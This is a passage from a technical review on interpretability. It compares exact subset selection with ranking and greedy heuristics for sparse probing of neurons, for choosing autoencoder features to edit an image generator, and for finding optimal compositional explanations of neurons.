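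The early results favoured exact selection. In *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, Bertsimas and colleagues simulated 500 examples of 100 variables, ten of which affected the target. Correlations between neighbouring variables ranged from 0.5 to 0.9. They tuned every method on separate validation data except forward greedy search, whose subset size, it later emerged, they chose by a formula. Exact selection generally predicted best and forward greedy search worst. The lasso kept too many variables, and more as the correlation rose. A harder test had 1,000 variables and only 50 examples. Each relevant variable had a highly correlated irrelevant neighbour, and the lasso tended to include both.

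Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2020) replied with a larger simulation study in *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?*. They objected that the earlier tests used signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) of roughly 2 to 10. In their experience, models of noisy observational data more typically explain about 20% of the variance, which corresponds to an SNR of 0.25, and an SNR of 6 is unheard of. They therefore tested ten values from 0.05 to 6.

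The lasso predicted better than best-subset selection until the signal-to-noise ratio passed a threshold, which depended on the setting. With a correlation of 0.35 between neighbouring variables and five relevant variables with equal coefficients, the threshold was about 1.22 for 100 examples of 10 variables and about 0.42 for 500 examples of 100 variables. With 1,000 variables and at most 100 examples, best-subset selection often failed to overtake the lasso at all. Higher correlations usually raised the threshold.

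Shrinkage explains much of this. Best-subset selection, in the form tested, fits its chosen variables without a penalty, so it also fits noise. The lasso shrinks its coefficients, which reduces this overfitting when the data are noisy but loses signal when there is little noise. Weakening the penalty reduces the shrinkage but lets in extra variables. The relaxed lasso performed best overall in the simulations. It takes a weighted average of the lasso's coefficients and those obtained by refitting the selected variables without a penalty, with the weight chosen on validation data.

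The comparison thus mixes two questions, which variables to select and how far to shrink their coefficients. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu, 2017) separated them by adding an L1 or ridge penalty to best-subset selection while keeping the limit on the number of variables. The penalty largely fixed best-subset selection's poor predictions at low SNR, and the resulting models were usually much sparser than the best lasso or ridge models. Modern exact solvers already include a ridge term to tighten their bounds, so the low-SNR results count less against them than against unpenalised best-subset selection.

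Hastie and colleagues also found that forward greedy search predicted about as well as best-subset selection throughout. They traced greedy search's earlier poor results to the formula Bertsimas and colleagues had used to choose its subset size. When validation data were used to choose the size instead, the difference mostly disappeared. Computing 50 greedy solutions for 100 variables took less than a second, while the exact method took about two hours.

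However, many of the best subsets reported in this comparison were not proven optimal. Hastie and colleagues gave the solver three minutes for each subset size. On average, it proved optimality for about 18 of the 50 sizes with 100 variables, and for fewer than two with 1,000 variables, including the trivial case of a one-variable subset. They acknowledge that the time limit may have hurt best-subset selection, especially with 1,000 variables and a strong signal.

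### Finding the right variables

A researcher who names three neurons cares more about whether they are the right three than about how well they predict. In *Variable selection in linear regression models*, Hanke, Dijkstra and colleagues (2023) tested how well selection methods find the right variables in 270 simulated scenarios, each repeated 100 times. In each scenario, 10 of the 100 to 1,000 variables affected the target. The score combined the share of selected variables that were correct with the share of correct variables that were selected, and each method used the tuning that turned out to maximise its score.

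Best-subset selection reliably performed best only when the signal was strong and the variables were nearly uncorrelated. Forward greedy search scored almost the same as best-subset selection. With correlated variables, the elastic net, which combines an L1 penalty with a ridge term, seemed to work better in practical settings.

This result differs from the three-neuron example, where the correlation between neurons 1 and 2 makes the shortcuts fail, because the signs are different. In the synthetic data that Hanke and colleagues used, every true coefficient is 1 and no correlation is negative. Each true variable's covariance with the target is therefore at least as large as its own coefficient, so each one looks useful by itself. The simulations by Hastie and colleagues have the same property. Neither set contains a variable like neuron 2, so their finding that greedy search does as well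 as exact selection is weak evidence about data with suppressors. Positive correlation instead produces near-duplicates, and noise can easily make the wrong duplicate fit slightly better, in which case an exact solver will select it.

*Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) repeats the earlier finding that best-subset selection often recovers strong signals accurately but includes spurious variables when the signal is weak. *What is in the model?* (2025) compares selection rules on simulated data with correlations of up to 0.9. With few candidate variables, at least 30% of the lasso's selections were false when its penalty was chosen by cross-validation. The rate was as low as 10% when the penalty was chosen by AIC, a criterion that counts each extra variable against a model, and as low as 3% for stepwise selection. Many of the lasso's false selections in that test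 therefore came from tuning it for prediction.

### A threshold in the number of examples

Bertsimas and Van Parys used their cutting-plane solver to study how recovery depends on the amount of data. They simulated 2,000 independent variables, ten of which affected the target with coefficients of 1 or −1, and gave both methods the correct subset size. For each sample size, they averaged results over 50 datasets and stopped the solver after fifteen minutes.

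The exact method recovered all ten variables once it had about 125 examples. The lasso needed about 180. Theory predicts that the lasso's threshold for independent Gaussian variables is

n₁ = (2k + σ²) log(p − k),

where p is the number of variables and σ² is the variance of the noise. With k = 10, p = 2,000 and very little noise, this gives 152.

The solving time changed at nearly the same point as the accuracy. Below about 125 examples, exact selection was impractical, and its running time grew roughly in line with the number of possible subsets. Above that, the solver usually finished quickly. More examples make the problem larger, but they also reduce the chance correlations between irrelevant variables and the target, which makes competing subsets easier to rule out. Bertsimas and Van Parys prove that when n is sufficiently far above n₁, their relaxation very probably selects the true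 variables by itself. They have no such proof for the range between 125 and 152, where the solver was still fast.

They also estimate that the best subset starts to carry useful information at around 50 examples. Between 50 and 125 examples, an exact answer would therefore be useful but was impractical to compute. In further tests, the threshold rose roughly in proportion to k and increased with noise, but raising the number of variables from 5,000 to 15,000 made little difference.

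The main experiment used an SNR of 400, so noise made up about a quarter of one percent of the target's variance. Even the noisiest test had an SNR of 9, above the level that Hastie and colleagues call unheard of. With independent variables, the exact method is better at finding the ten variables only over a narrow range of sample sizes. By 180 examples, the lasso finds them too if the number of variables is specified. When cross-validation chose the number, the lasso kept adding irrelevant variables, while exact selection mostly avoided them.

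These results concern regression, whereas probes are usually classifiers. In *Differentially Private High-dimensional Variable Selection via Integer Programming*, Prastakos, Behdin and Mazumder (2025) applied a related cutting-plane method to both squared error and hinge loss, with up to 10,000 variables. They wanted to select variables without revealing any individual's data, and they report good recovery of the true subset. Their conditions were also fairly easy, with five relevant variables, an SNR of 5 and a correlation parameter of 0.1.

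### Do neural activations meet these conditions?

Exact search helps most when variables cancel one another, the signal is strong and there are enough examples. None of the studies above measured these conditions in a neural network, so we have to infer whether they hold there from what is known about neurons more generally.

Having enough data is the easiest condition to meet. A researcher can run a model on as much text as can be labeled, and labels such as "French" are easy to get. For five neurons out of 2,048, the formula for n₁ gives about 76 examples when there is almost no noise. Activations are neither independent nor Gaussian, so the real requirement could be far higher, but probing datasets can easily contain thousands of examples. Plentiful data also help greedy search and L1 penalties, which weakens one argument for exact search. The errors that remain are mostly of the kind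 in the three-neuron example, which more data cannot fix.

The strength of the signal depends on the property. For French, a single neuron gives such a clear signal that ranking finds it too. Falsehood is harder, since the probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained on it needed about a thousand neurons to do well. If a probe is limited to five neurons, the contribution of the others acts much like noise. A proof would help most after a failed search like this one, but a weak signal tends to make the proof slow.

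Cancellation is the condition that matters most, but there is little evidence about it. The three "social security" neurons do not demonstrate it, because their detector is a sum and each neuron should look useful to a greedy search. The Inception neuron for cat faces and car fronts is more like neuron 1. If another neuron in its layer responded only to car fronts, subtracting that neuron's activation would give a cleaner cat detector. Such pairs seem likely wherever neurons have several functions, but it is unknown how often they beat the best alternative.

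A researcher looking for such a pair would also have to keep the car neuron in the candidate pool. If cars are equally common in images with and without cats, the neuron's average activation is the same in both groups. A preliminary filter based on differences in average activation would then discard it, and an exact search over the remaining neurons would certify a worse pair.

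## Does exact selection find better neurons and features than ranking does?

Two studies have compared exact selection with ranking in large trained models, one on the neurons of language models and the other on autoencoder features in an image generator. Both filter components by average activation before the exact search, so neither could have found a pair like the cat and car neurons. They measure how much exact search improves on ranking among components that already look useful individually.

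### Optimal sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the exact method to interpretability as optimal sparse probing. For each property, they use the cutting-plane method to train a linear support vector machine on one layer's activations, with hinge loss, a ridge term and a limit of k neurons. They then discard the coefficients and fit an ordinary logistic regression to the selected neurons.

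They compared exact selection with simpler methods on their full set of over 100 properties, which ranged from programming languages and parts of speech to LaTeX features and facts about people. The seven Pythia models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Three of the simpler methods score each neuron separately, using the mean difference in activation between the two classes, mutual information, or the F-statistic, which compares the variation between the classes with the variation within them. A fourth fits a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to all the candidates and ranks them by the size of their coefficients.

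The table gives the F1 score on held-out data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of positive examples that the probe finds. Each figure is an average over models and properties, using the best layer for each combination.

| k | Random neurons | Mean difference | F-statistic | L1 regression | Mutual information | Exact method |
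|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 0.663 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.863 | 0.876 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 0.712 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.876 | 0.891 |
| 6 | 0.729 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.880 | 0.896 |
| 7 | 0.743 | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.902 | 0.884 | 0.899 |
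| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.902 |
| Runtime in seconds | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 32.2 | 53.0 |

Exact selection scores highest for two to five neurons and L1 regression for six to eight, but the margins are small. At k = 3, exact selection beats the mean-difference ranking by 0.009 and takes about 180 times as long. The advantage looks larger when counted in neurons, since five exactly chosen neurons score 0.891 and the mean-difference ranking needs eight to reach 0.890. Someone who wants to explain a property by naming neurons might accept a minute's wait for that reduction, but L1 regression achieves nearly the same reduction in eight seconds.

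An optimal subset can score lower than a heuristic's choice here because the solver minimises hinge loss plus a ridge penalty on the training data, while the table reports the F1 score of a refitted probe on new data. This difference must explain the tiny deficit at k = 1, since the neuron with the largest mean difference always passes the filter and the exact method could have chosen it. At k = 8, the deficit could also arise because L1 regression chose from 1,024 neurons and the exact method from only 50, or because the exact solver often ran out of time.

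Exact selection may also matter a lot for a few properties, even if the averages don't show it. It can't improve much on ranking for a property like French, where one neuron is nearly enough.

### What the solver proved

For every method, Gurnee and colleagues first kept the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer. For the exact method, they cut these to 50. Fifty neurons form 19,600 triples, while the 2,048 neurons in a layer of the smallest model form about 1.43 billion. The proof therefore covers about one in 73,000 of that layer's triples, and about one in 37 million in the largest model, where a layer has 16,384 neurons.

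With only 50 candidates, a computer testing a thousand probes a second could try all 19,600 triples in twenty seconds, without a clever algorithm. Cutting planes become valuable at k = 8, where there are about 537 million subsets and testing them all would take six days. But Gurnee and colleagues report that the solver often reached its 60-second limit, especially for larger k. When it stops early, it hasn't proved that its subset is the best even among the 50 candidates, so some of the results in the "exact" column are heuristic.

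The filter may also remove useful neurons. In an experiment on compound words such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues usually found one to five neurons with clearly higher F1 scores than the rest, but all of the top 50 still scored well. Many neurons below a cut-off of 50 may therefore also carry some information.

They also often had to set the ridge penalty fairly high to make the solver converge faster. This can push exact selection towards simple ranking. A strong penalty keeps the coefficients small, and if every score u stays between −1 and 1, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yu) is simply 1 − yu. With the two classes weighted equally, the average loss plus the penalty is then

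1 − ½ Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²,

where dⱼ is the difference in neuron j's average activation between the classes and λ is the weight of the penalty. The best coefficient is dⱼ/4λ, which lowers the total by dⱼ²/16λ whichever other neurons the probe uses. The optimal subset is therefore the k neurons with the largest mean differences. In this limit, the solver spends its time certifying the mean-difference ranking, and a suppressor with dⱼ = 0 contributes nothing. The penalties in the experiments may not have been that strong, but some of the agreement between exact selection and ranking could come from this effect.

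It takes little computation to check whether the filter removed something important. Once the solver has found the best triple in the pool, that triple's fit gives the value (γ/2)rⱼ² for every neuron in the layer, including those outside the pool. The resulting cut holds for every triple in the layer, so no triple can have a loss below the chosen triple's loss, plus the sum of its three values, minus the sum of the three largest values in the layer. For example, if the chosen triple has a loss of 0.30 and values of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, and the largest values in the layer are 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05, the bound is 0.30 + 0.12 − 0.16 = 0.26.

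This check can also reveal a missing suppressor. In the earlier example with three neurons, neuron 2 has no correlation with the target, so a filter would discard it. But its covariance with the error that remains after fitting neurons 1 and 3 is −4/9, so its r is not zero, and a researcher who computed r would know to put the neuron back.

Newer solvers may make such a small pool unnecessary. Liu and colleagues simulated data with 16,000 examples and 16,000 variables, which is close to the number of neurons in a layer of the largest Pythia model. They solved the relaxation at the start of the search in under 100 seconds for both linear and logistic regression. The relaxation gives only a lower bound, and real neurons may be harder than simulated variables, but the bound would apply to nearly a whole layer instead of 50 neurons.

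Gurnee and colleagues suggest using fast heuristics to find the relevant neurons and layers, then exact methods to improve and verify the solution. This is sensible if the heuristic picks the layer and supplies a starting subset. If it also discards most of the neurons, the exact method verifies only the choice among those that remain. For wide ranges of k, they recommend adaptive thresholding, the repeated refitting and pruning described earlier, which they used to go from 256 neurons down to one. They reserve the exact method for researchers who need a formal guarantee.

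### Exhaustive search on small autoencoders

An exhaustive search needs no filter or solver, but it is only possible with few candidates. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small sparse autoencoders on simulated data in which each concept is a cluster of points. They then looked for the group of features that best matches each cluster, counting a point as a match only if every feature in the group is active on it.

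Groups of features can do much better than single features on this test. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single feature of one autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.405, and seven features together reached 0.887. Zhang and colleagues chose those seven by ranking features on their individual F1 scores. In their comparison, ranking reached almost the same best F1 as an exhaustive search but needed more features. This matches the results in the language models, where ranking lost little accuracy but needed more neurons.

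Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ranking is a near-optimal heuristic. This is reasonable for their type of group, but it may not carry over to probes. A group that requires all its features to be active cannot subtract one feature from another, so it cannot use a suppressor. They also ran the exhaustive search only on the simulated data. On real images and reviews, they compared heuristics with each other, and which one needed the fewest features depended on the type of autoencoder.

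### Switching off the selected neurons

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much their neurons affect a model's output, and the effect varied by model. In the smallest model, fixing the French neuron at zero raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the largest, which has over forty times as many neurons, fixing one neuron at zero raised it by only 0.2%.

The neurons for facts about people had very little effect. Gurnee and colleagues tested them by giving the models a few worked examples and asking them to classify people by gender, occupation, or whether they were alive. They suggest that an earlier part of the model may have already worked out the fact, with the neuron only responding to it, or that other neurons may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

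When a researcher switches off a group of neurons, exact selection could even make the problem worse. Suppose four neurons each predict a person's gender with 95% accuracy and make the same mistakes. The best pair for a probe is one of these four plus some other neuron that corrects a few of the mistakes. The remaining three add nothing to the probe, so the solver leaves them out, and switching off the optimal pair leaves their information intact. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sparse probing can miss important neurons that are redundant in the dataset, and suggest pruning repeatedly to find them all.

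### Features in an image generator

In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) tested the exact method directly on interventions. The candidates were the 5,120 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on one block of SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model. For each of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs or towers, Baker generated 25 images and used a segmentation model to mark which patches showed the object. The probes had to distinguish these patches from the other patches in the same images.

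Three inexpensive methods chose features for each object:

- The exact method followed the code of Gurnee and colleagues, with the HiGHS solver in place of the commercial solver Gurobi. It started from the 50 features with the largest mean difference and searched for the best subset of each size from eight down to one, with 60 seconds for each size.
- Adaptive thresholding started from 64 features chosen by the same ranking and pruned them in steps.
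- ESSI, Baker's own method, ranks features by how much larger a share of the total activation they have on the object than on other objects, and keeps the top k.

All three then used the smallest number of features whose probe reached 95% of the accuracy of a probe on every feature.

Baker also ran two compute-intensive methods. SAeUron uses a ranking similar to ESSI's, but sets the number of features and the strength of the edit by generating images. Baker's version tested 56 combinations of these two settings on 980 prompts for each object. CASL trains a separate map from features to edits and keeps only the top feature.

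To remove an object, Baker rescaled its features by a negative factor and regenerated the images. Baker then used an image classifier to measure the share of 50 images of the object that it no longer recognised as that object, and the share of 950 other images whose objects it still recognised. Without any edit, the average of the two shares would be about 0.5. Baker set the strength of each edit either automatically with a probe or by searching over generated images.

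| Method | Removed (automatic) | Others kept (automatic) | Average (automatic) | Removed (searched) | Others kept (searched) | Average (searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 0.676 | 0.990 | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.995 | 0.911 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.668 | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.996 | 0.845 |
| Exact method | 0.678 | 0.981 | 0.830 | 0.615 | 0.993 | 0.804 |
| SAeUron | 0.722 | 0.978 | 0.850 | 0.937 | 0.983 | 0.960 |
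| CASL, same block | 0.285 | 0.722 | 0.503 | 0.191 | 0.812 | 0.502 |
| CASL, middle block | 0.455 | 0.518 | 0.486 | 0.254 | 0.738 | 0.496 |

To insert an object, Baker added the directions of that object's features to the part of an image that showed something else. The score is the change in the classifier's output for the inserted object, divided by the average change for the other 19. Baker tried a strength chosen for insertion and the two removal strengths with their signs reversed.

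| Method | Insertion strength | Automatic removal strength, reversed | Searched removal strength, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 1.994 | 1.570 | 2.641 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 2.481 | 1.760 | 2.520 |
| Exact method | 1.860 | 1.411 | 1.882 |
| SAeUron | 2.592 | 1.395 | 2.476 |
| CASL, same block | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.510 |
| CASL, middle block | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.625 |

Selecting features for one object took 27.8 trillion arithmetic operations with ESSI or adaptive thresholding and 27.9 trillion with the exact method. CASL needed 56.3 quadrillion and SAeUron 250 quadrillion. These counts don't predict running time well, because the exact method could spend up to eight minutes per object in the solver alone.

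Exact selection was therefore no better on average than the other two methods that need little compute, and it was the worst of the three at insertion. For 12 of the 20 objects, it almost certainly selected the same features as adaptive thresholding, because the two methods had identical scores on all three insertion tests and both removal averages. Exact selection matched ESSI in the same way for six objects, and all three methods matched for five.

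Adaptive thresholding and the exact method differed on these eight objects, shown with their removal averages at the searched strength:

| Object | Adaptive thresholding | Exact method |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.500 | 0.854 |
| Birds | 0.995 | 0.483 |
| Dogs | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| Flame | 0.831 | 0.500 |
| Horses | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Human | 0.500 | 0.655 |
| Sandwiches | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Statues | 1.000 | 1.000 |

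The exact method's lower average comes entirely from birds, dogs and flame; the method did much better on architecture. With 20 objects and a single random seed, the lower average is weak evidence that exact selection is worse. The order of the methods also depends on the block. In the middle block, with automatic strengths, the exact method had a removal average of 0.722, ahead of adaptive thresholding at 0.710 and ESSI at 0.694.

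### Why better probes did not give better edits

The ridge penalty may be one reason the exact method didn't find better features than the heuristics, even though it optimises the probe's training objective more thoroughly. Baker used the default settings of the original code, which divide each feature by ten times its standard deviation and set the ridge weight to half the square root of the number of patches. For 10,000 patches, this is equivalent to minimising the average hinge loss plus 0.5 times the sum of squared coefficients on features with unit variance. In the three-neuron example, which used squared error, a weight of 0.11 was enough to make the wrong pair optimal. The two losses are not directly comparable, but a penalty this large may well have made the exact search's selections more like those of the mean-difference ranking.

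The edits also ignore the signs of the probe's coefficients. The filter uses absolute differences, so a feature that is active mainly on the background can pass it and then get a negative coefficient in the probe. Baker's insertion adds the direction of every selected feature, so inserting a dog could also add grass. Such an edit would handle suppressors badly, and exact search has its clearest advantage with suppressors. ESSI is less prone to this problem because it keeps only features that account for a larger share of the activation on the object than on other objects.

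Redundancy probably matters too. A probe needs only enough features to recognise a dog, but an edit that removes dogs may have to change every feature that helps to draw one. Baker's rule makes this problem worse because it takes the smallest subset that reaches 95% of the full accuracy. A more efficient selection method can reach that threshold with fewer features, so the edit can leave more of the features that draw the dog unchanged.

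The labels are another possible cause. The exact method and adaptive thresholding compare an object with the background of its own images, so a feature for animals in general could do as well as one for dogs. ESSI and SAeUron rank features by comparing the object with other objects, which is closer to what the removal test measures.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) also gives direct evidence, from the Gemma 2 language models, that features which detect a concept are often not the ones that produce it. The paper scores each feature using the tokens that its direction promotes most strongly when read directly as a prediction. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on the text that the model generates. Features with high output scores were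 much better for steering the model, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. A probe uses only activations, so even a perfect search for the best probe optimises for detecting a concept rather than producing it.

SAeUron's results fit this explanation. Its ranking is about as simple as ESSI's, but it chooses how many features to use by their effect on generated images. It had the best average removal at both strengths, though some of that lead may come from tuning on prompts with the same 50 artistic styles as the test. CASL also learns from generated images but did badly, which Baker attributes to using a different model and different concepts from the original work.

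Few others seem to have used exact probing so far. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes probes on the autoencoder features with the largest average difference between classes, with no exact step. Work on steering also relies on such statistics, and often uses far more features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports tests with 100 to 1,500 features at a time, more than the exact method's entire pool of 50 candidates.

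## How often does approximate search give a neuron the wrong description?

Sparse probing starts from a property and looks for neurons that encode it. Researchers also start from a neuron and look for the description that best fits the inputs that activate it. There can be billions of candidate descriptions, so they usually use approximate search here too. An exact method now exists for one kind of description, and comparing its results with those of approximate search shows how often approximate search misses the best description.

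### Descriptions as logical formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons in an image classifier with logical formulas called compositional explanations. They used images whose pixels are labelled with objects, parts, colours and scenes. Each neuron has an activation at every position in an image, and they counted it as active at the 0.5% of positions across the dataset where its activation was highest. A formula joins labels with AND, OR and AND NOT, and picks out the pixels that satisfy it. For one neuron, the search returned "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

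The overlap score, also known as intersection over union, measures how well a formula fits:

overlap = (active pixels that satisfy the formula) / (pixels that are active, satisfy the formula, or both).

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two regions share no pixels. Here is an invented image of 16 pixels, with a dot where the neuron is active:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| table, white, drawer ● | table, white, drawer ● | table | table |
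| table, white ● | table, white ● | table | table |
| white | white | table | table |
| white | white | white | no label |

"Table" covers all four active pixels and six others, so it scores 4/10 = 0.40. "White" scores 4/9 = 0.44. "Drawer" covers two active pixels and nothing else, so it scores 2/4 = 0.50. "Table AND white" covers exactly the active pixels and scores 1.

Mu and Andreas searched for formulas with beam search, which scores each label on its own and keeps the best few (the beam). It then extends each of these with every other label and connective, keeps the best few results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length. Forward greedy search is the special case that keeps only one formula at each step. In the example, it would keep "drawer" and never try "table AND white", even though no extension of "drawer" scores above 0.50. Greedy search fails on suppressor neurons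 in the same way.

A beam of two formulas would solve this example, because "white" comes second. But real datasets can have over a thousand labels, and the beam usually holds only five or ten formulas. With 1,198 labels and at most three per formula, there are about 15 billion formulas, including reordered duplicates. Testing them all for one neuron would take about two and a half years at five milliseconds per formula.

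### How the exact search works

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, avoid most of this work by calculating with pixel counts. They separate pixels that have exactly one label from pixels that have several, and rewrite the overlap score as

overlap = (I₁ + I₂) / (A + E₁ + E₂).

A is the number of active pixels. I₁ and I₂ count the active pixels that the formula covers, and E₁ and E₂ count the inactive pixels it covers. The subscript 1 marks single-label pixels and 2 marks the rest.

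The split helps because connectives have a predictable effect on single-label pixels. OR keeps those on both sides, AND removes them all, and AND NOT keeps those on the left. For pixels with several labels, the counts give only a range. If m active pixels have several labels, and two labels cover a and b of them, then joining the two with AND covers between a + b − m and the smaller of a and b. In the example, m, a and b are all 4 for "table" and "white", so the combination covers exactly four. Every inactive pixel has at most one label, so AND removes them all. We can therefore tell from the counts that the score is 1, without comparing pixel by pixel.

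The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the score of every extension of a formula. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels. A formula covers 200 of them, along with 1,500 inactive pixels, of which 1,000 have a single label. The formula can take one more label, and no label covers more than 180 active pixels. The best formula found so far scores 0.16.

- OR can add at most 180 active pixels and cannot remove any inactive ones. The ceiling is 380/2,500 = 0.152.
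- AND NOT cannot remove the 1,000 single-label inactive pixels, because no other label covers them. The ceiling is 200/2,000 = 0.10.
- AND might remove every inactive pixel and keep 180 active ones. The ceiling is 180/1,000 = 0.18.

The search can discard every extension by OR or AND NOT, but it still has to check extensions by AND. When several labels can be added, it sums the largest counts among the labels. If the connectives can be mixed, it combines the most favourable numerator with the most favourable denominator.

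At each step, the search examines the open formula with the highest ceiling. It first calculates ceilings from totals for the whole dataset, which is fast, and recalculates them image by image only for formulas that reach the front of the queue. It also calculates guaranteed minimum scores, so it can often discard formulas before it has scored any exactly. As in branch-and-bound, the proof is complete when no open formula has a ceiling above the best score.

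The guarantee covers formulas that use each label once, stay within the maximum length and are built from left to right, one label at a time. The last condition excludes "(table AND white) OR (chair AND black)".

### What the guarantee costs

La Rosa and Gilpin tested 50 randomly chosen neurons from the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes. They allowed three labels per formula and used a beam width of five. The easiest of the three datasets, Cityscapes, has 25 labels that never overlap. An extended version of ADE20K is harder, with 847 labels that also never overlap. Broden is the hardest, with 1,198 labels that often overlap.

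The experiments compared the exact method with three versions of beam search. The first scores every candidate. The second uses bounds from *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023), which estimate overlap from rectangles drawn around and inside the labelled regions. The third uses the new pixel counts. All three return the same formula, because the bounds only rule out candidates that could not enter the beam.

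| Seconds per neuron | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 0.08 | 91 | 5,768 |
| Beam search, new bounds | 0.17 | 12 | 123 |
| Beam search, earlier bounds | 10 | 38 | 102 |
| Beam search, plain | 2.8 | 450 | 5,929 |

The exact search takes 64 times as long in the hardest setting as in the middle one, although the number of possible formulas rises less than threefold. Overlapping labels probably account for most of the slowdown. When labels don't overlap, combining two with AND leaves no pixels and AND NOT changes nothing, so only OR matters and the counts give exact scores. In the two easier settings, the search had to check only one formula per neuron against the actual pixels. In the hardest, it checked 47 on average, after estimating scores for about 128 million.

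La Rosa and Gilpin emphasise that exact search takes about as long as plain beam search in the hardest setting, but the fastest beam search is 56 times faster than both in that setting. For a layer of 512 neurons, exact search would take about 34 days on their single graphics card, and the fastest beam search would take about 15 hours.

### How often beam search falls short

In the hardest setting, La Rosa and Gilpin classify 9% of beam-search formulas as non-optimal for ResNet18, and 23% and 39% for two other image classifiers, AlexNet and DenseNet161. These figures include some formulas that have the same score as the optimum but connect the same labels differently. The second column below excludes these ties. The average scores cover all the neurons for which the two methods gave different formulas.

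| Model | Different formula | Lower score | Average score, beam | Average score, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | about 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | about 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | about 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The choice between tied formulas can still matter to a reader. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so nothing supports that reading. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which doesn't suggest this. La Rosa and Gilpin reasonably prefer the second formula, but both formulas have the same overlap score.

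Where the scores differ, the difference is usually small. Exact search raises them by 5% to 7% on average. By comparison, Mu and Andreas raised the average score in their image model from 0.059 to 0.099 by allowing ten labels instead of one.

Descriptions with similar scores can still be very different. For one AlexNet neuron, beam search gave "(road AND street) AND NOT white", with a score of 0.028, and exact search gave "(waiting room OR poolroom) AND floor", with 0.031. For a ResNet18 neuron, the description changed from "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow" to "(pillow OR pool table) OR swimming pool", and the score rose from 0.044 to 0.047. In other cases the change is trivial. For a neuron described by houses and roofs, exact search excluded outdoor garages instead of manufactured homes, which raised the score by 0.0001.

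The highest failure rate, 39%, also seems to come largely from neurons that no short formula describes well. La Rosa and Gilpin treat a neuron with a score below 0.04 as uninterpretable, and say that optimality is not of interest for such neurons. They show the first nine neurons in each model for which the methods disagree. Even with the optimal formula, seven of the nine in DenseNet161 score below 0.04, compared with four in AlexNet and none in ResNet18. The 39% might therefore fall considerably if we counted only neurons that a formula describes reasonably well.

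### Is a higher-scoring formula a better explanation?

Overlap is a sensible score to maximise. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. A score that measures only how many of the neuron's active images fit the description rates "animal" as highly as "pet", and one that measures only how many of the described images activate the neuron rates "dog" as highly. Overlap rates "pet" highest. They also tested 18 measures by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Overlap was one of five that passed, though they consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure.

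Still, the optimal formulas fit poorly. If a formula and a neuron cover equally many pixels, a score of 0.077 means they share only about a seventh of them. A proof that no three-label formula does better rules out the search as the cause of the poor fit and suggests that the neuron responds to something three labels cannot express.

Allowing more labels never lowers the optimal score, so researchers cannot use the score to decide how long a description should be. La Rosa and colleagues (2023) warn that longer formulas can inflate the score. They also ran their method on untrained networks, and it still returned formulas, such as "black OR blue OR grey".

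Differences as small as those between beam and exact search may also depend on which images happen to be in the dataset. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a limit on this kind of error. With C candidate descriptions and n independent samples, there is a 95% chance that no measured score is off by more than

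√(ln(2C/0.05) / 2n).

For overlap, n counts only samples where the neuron is active or the description applies. With 15 billion formulas, it would take about 3.4 million such samples to guarantee that a difference of 0.004, the average for ResNet18, is real. Pixels in the same image are far from independent, so even a large dataset may not contain enough independent samples. However, the limit is pessimistic because it ignores similarities between formulas.

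Yan and colleagues also propose a more practical check, which is to resample the dataset many times (they used 100 resamples) and count how often the same description is chosen. With the exact method in the hardest setting, 100 resamples would take about 160 hours per neuron, so this would make sense only for a few important neurons.

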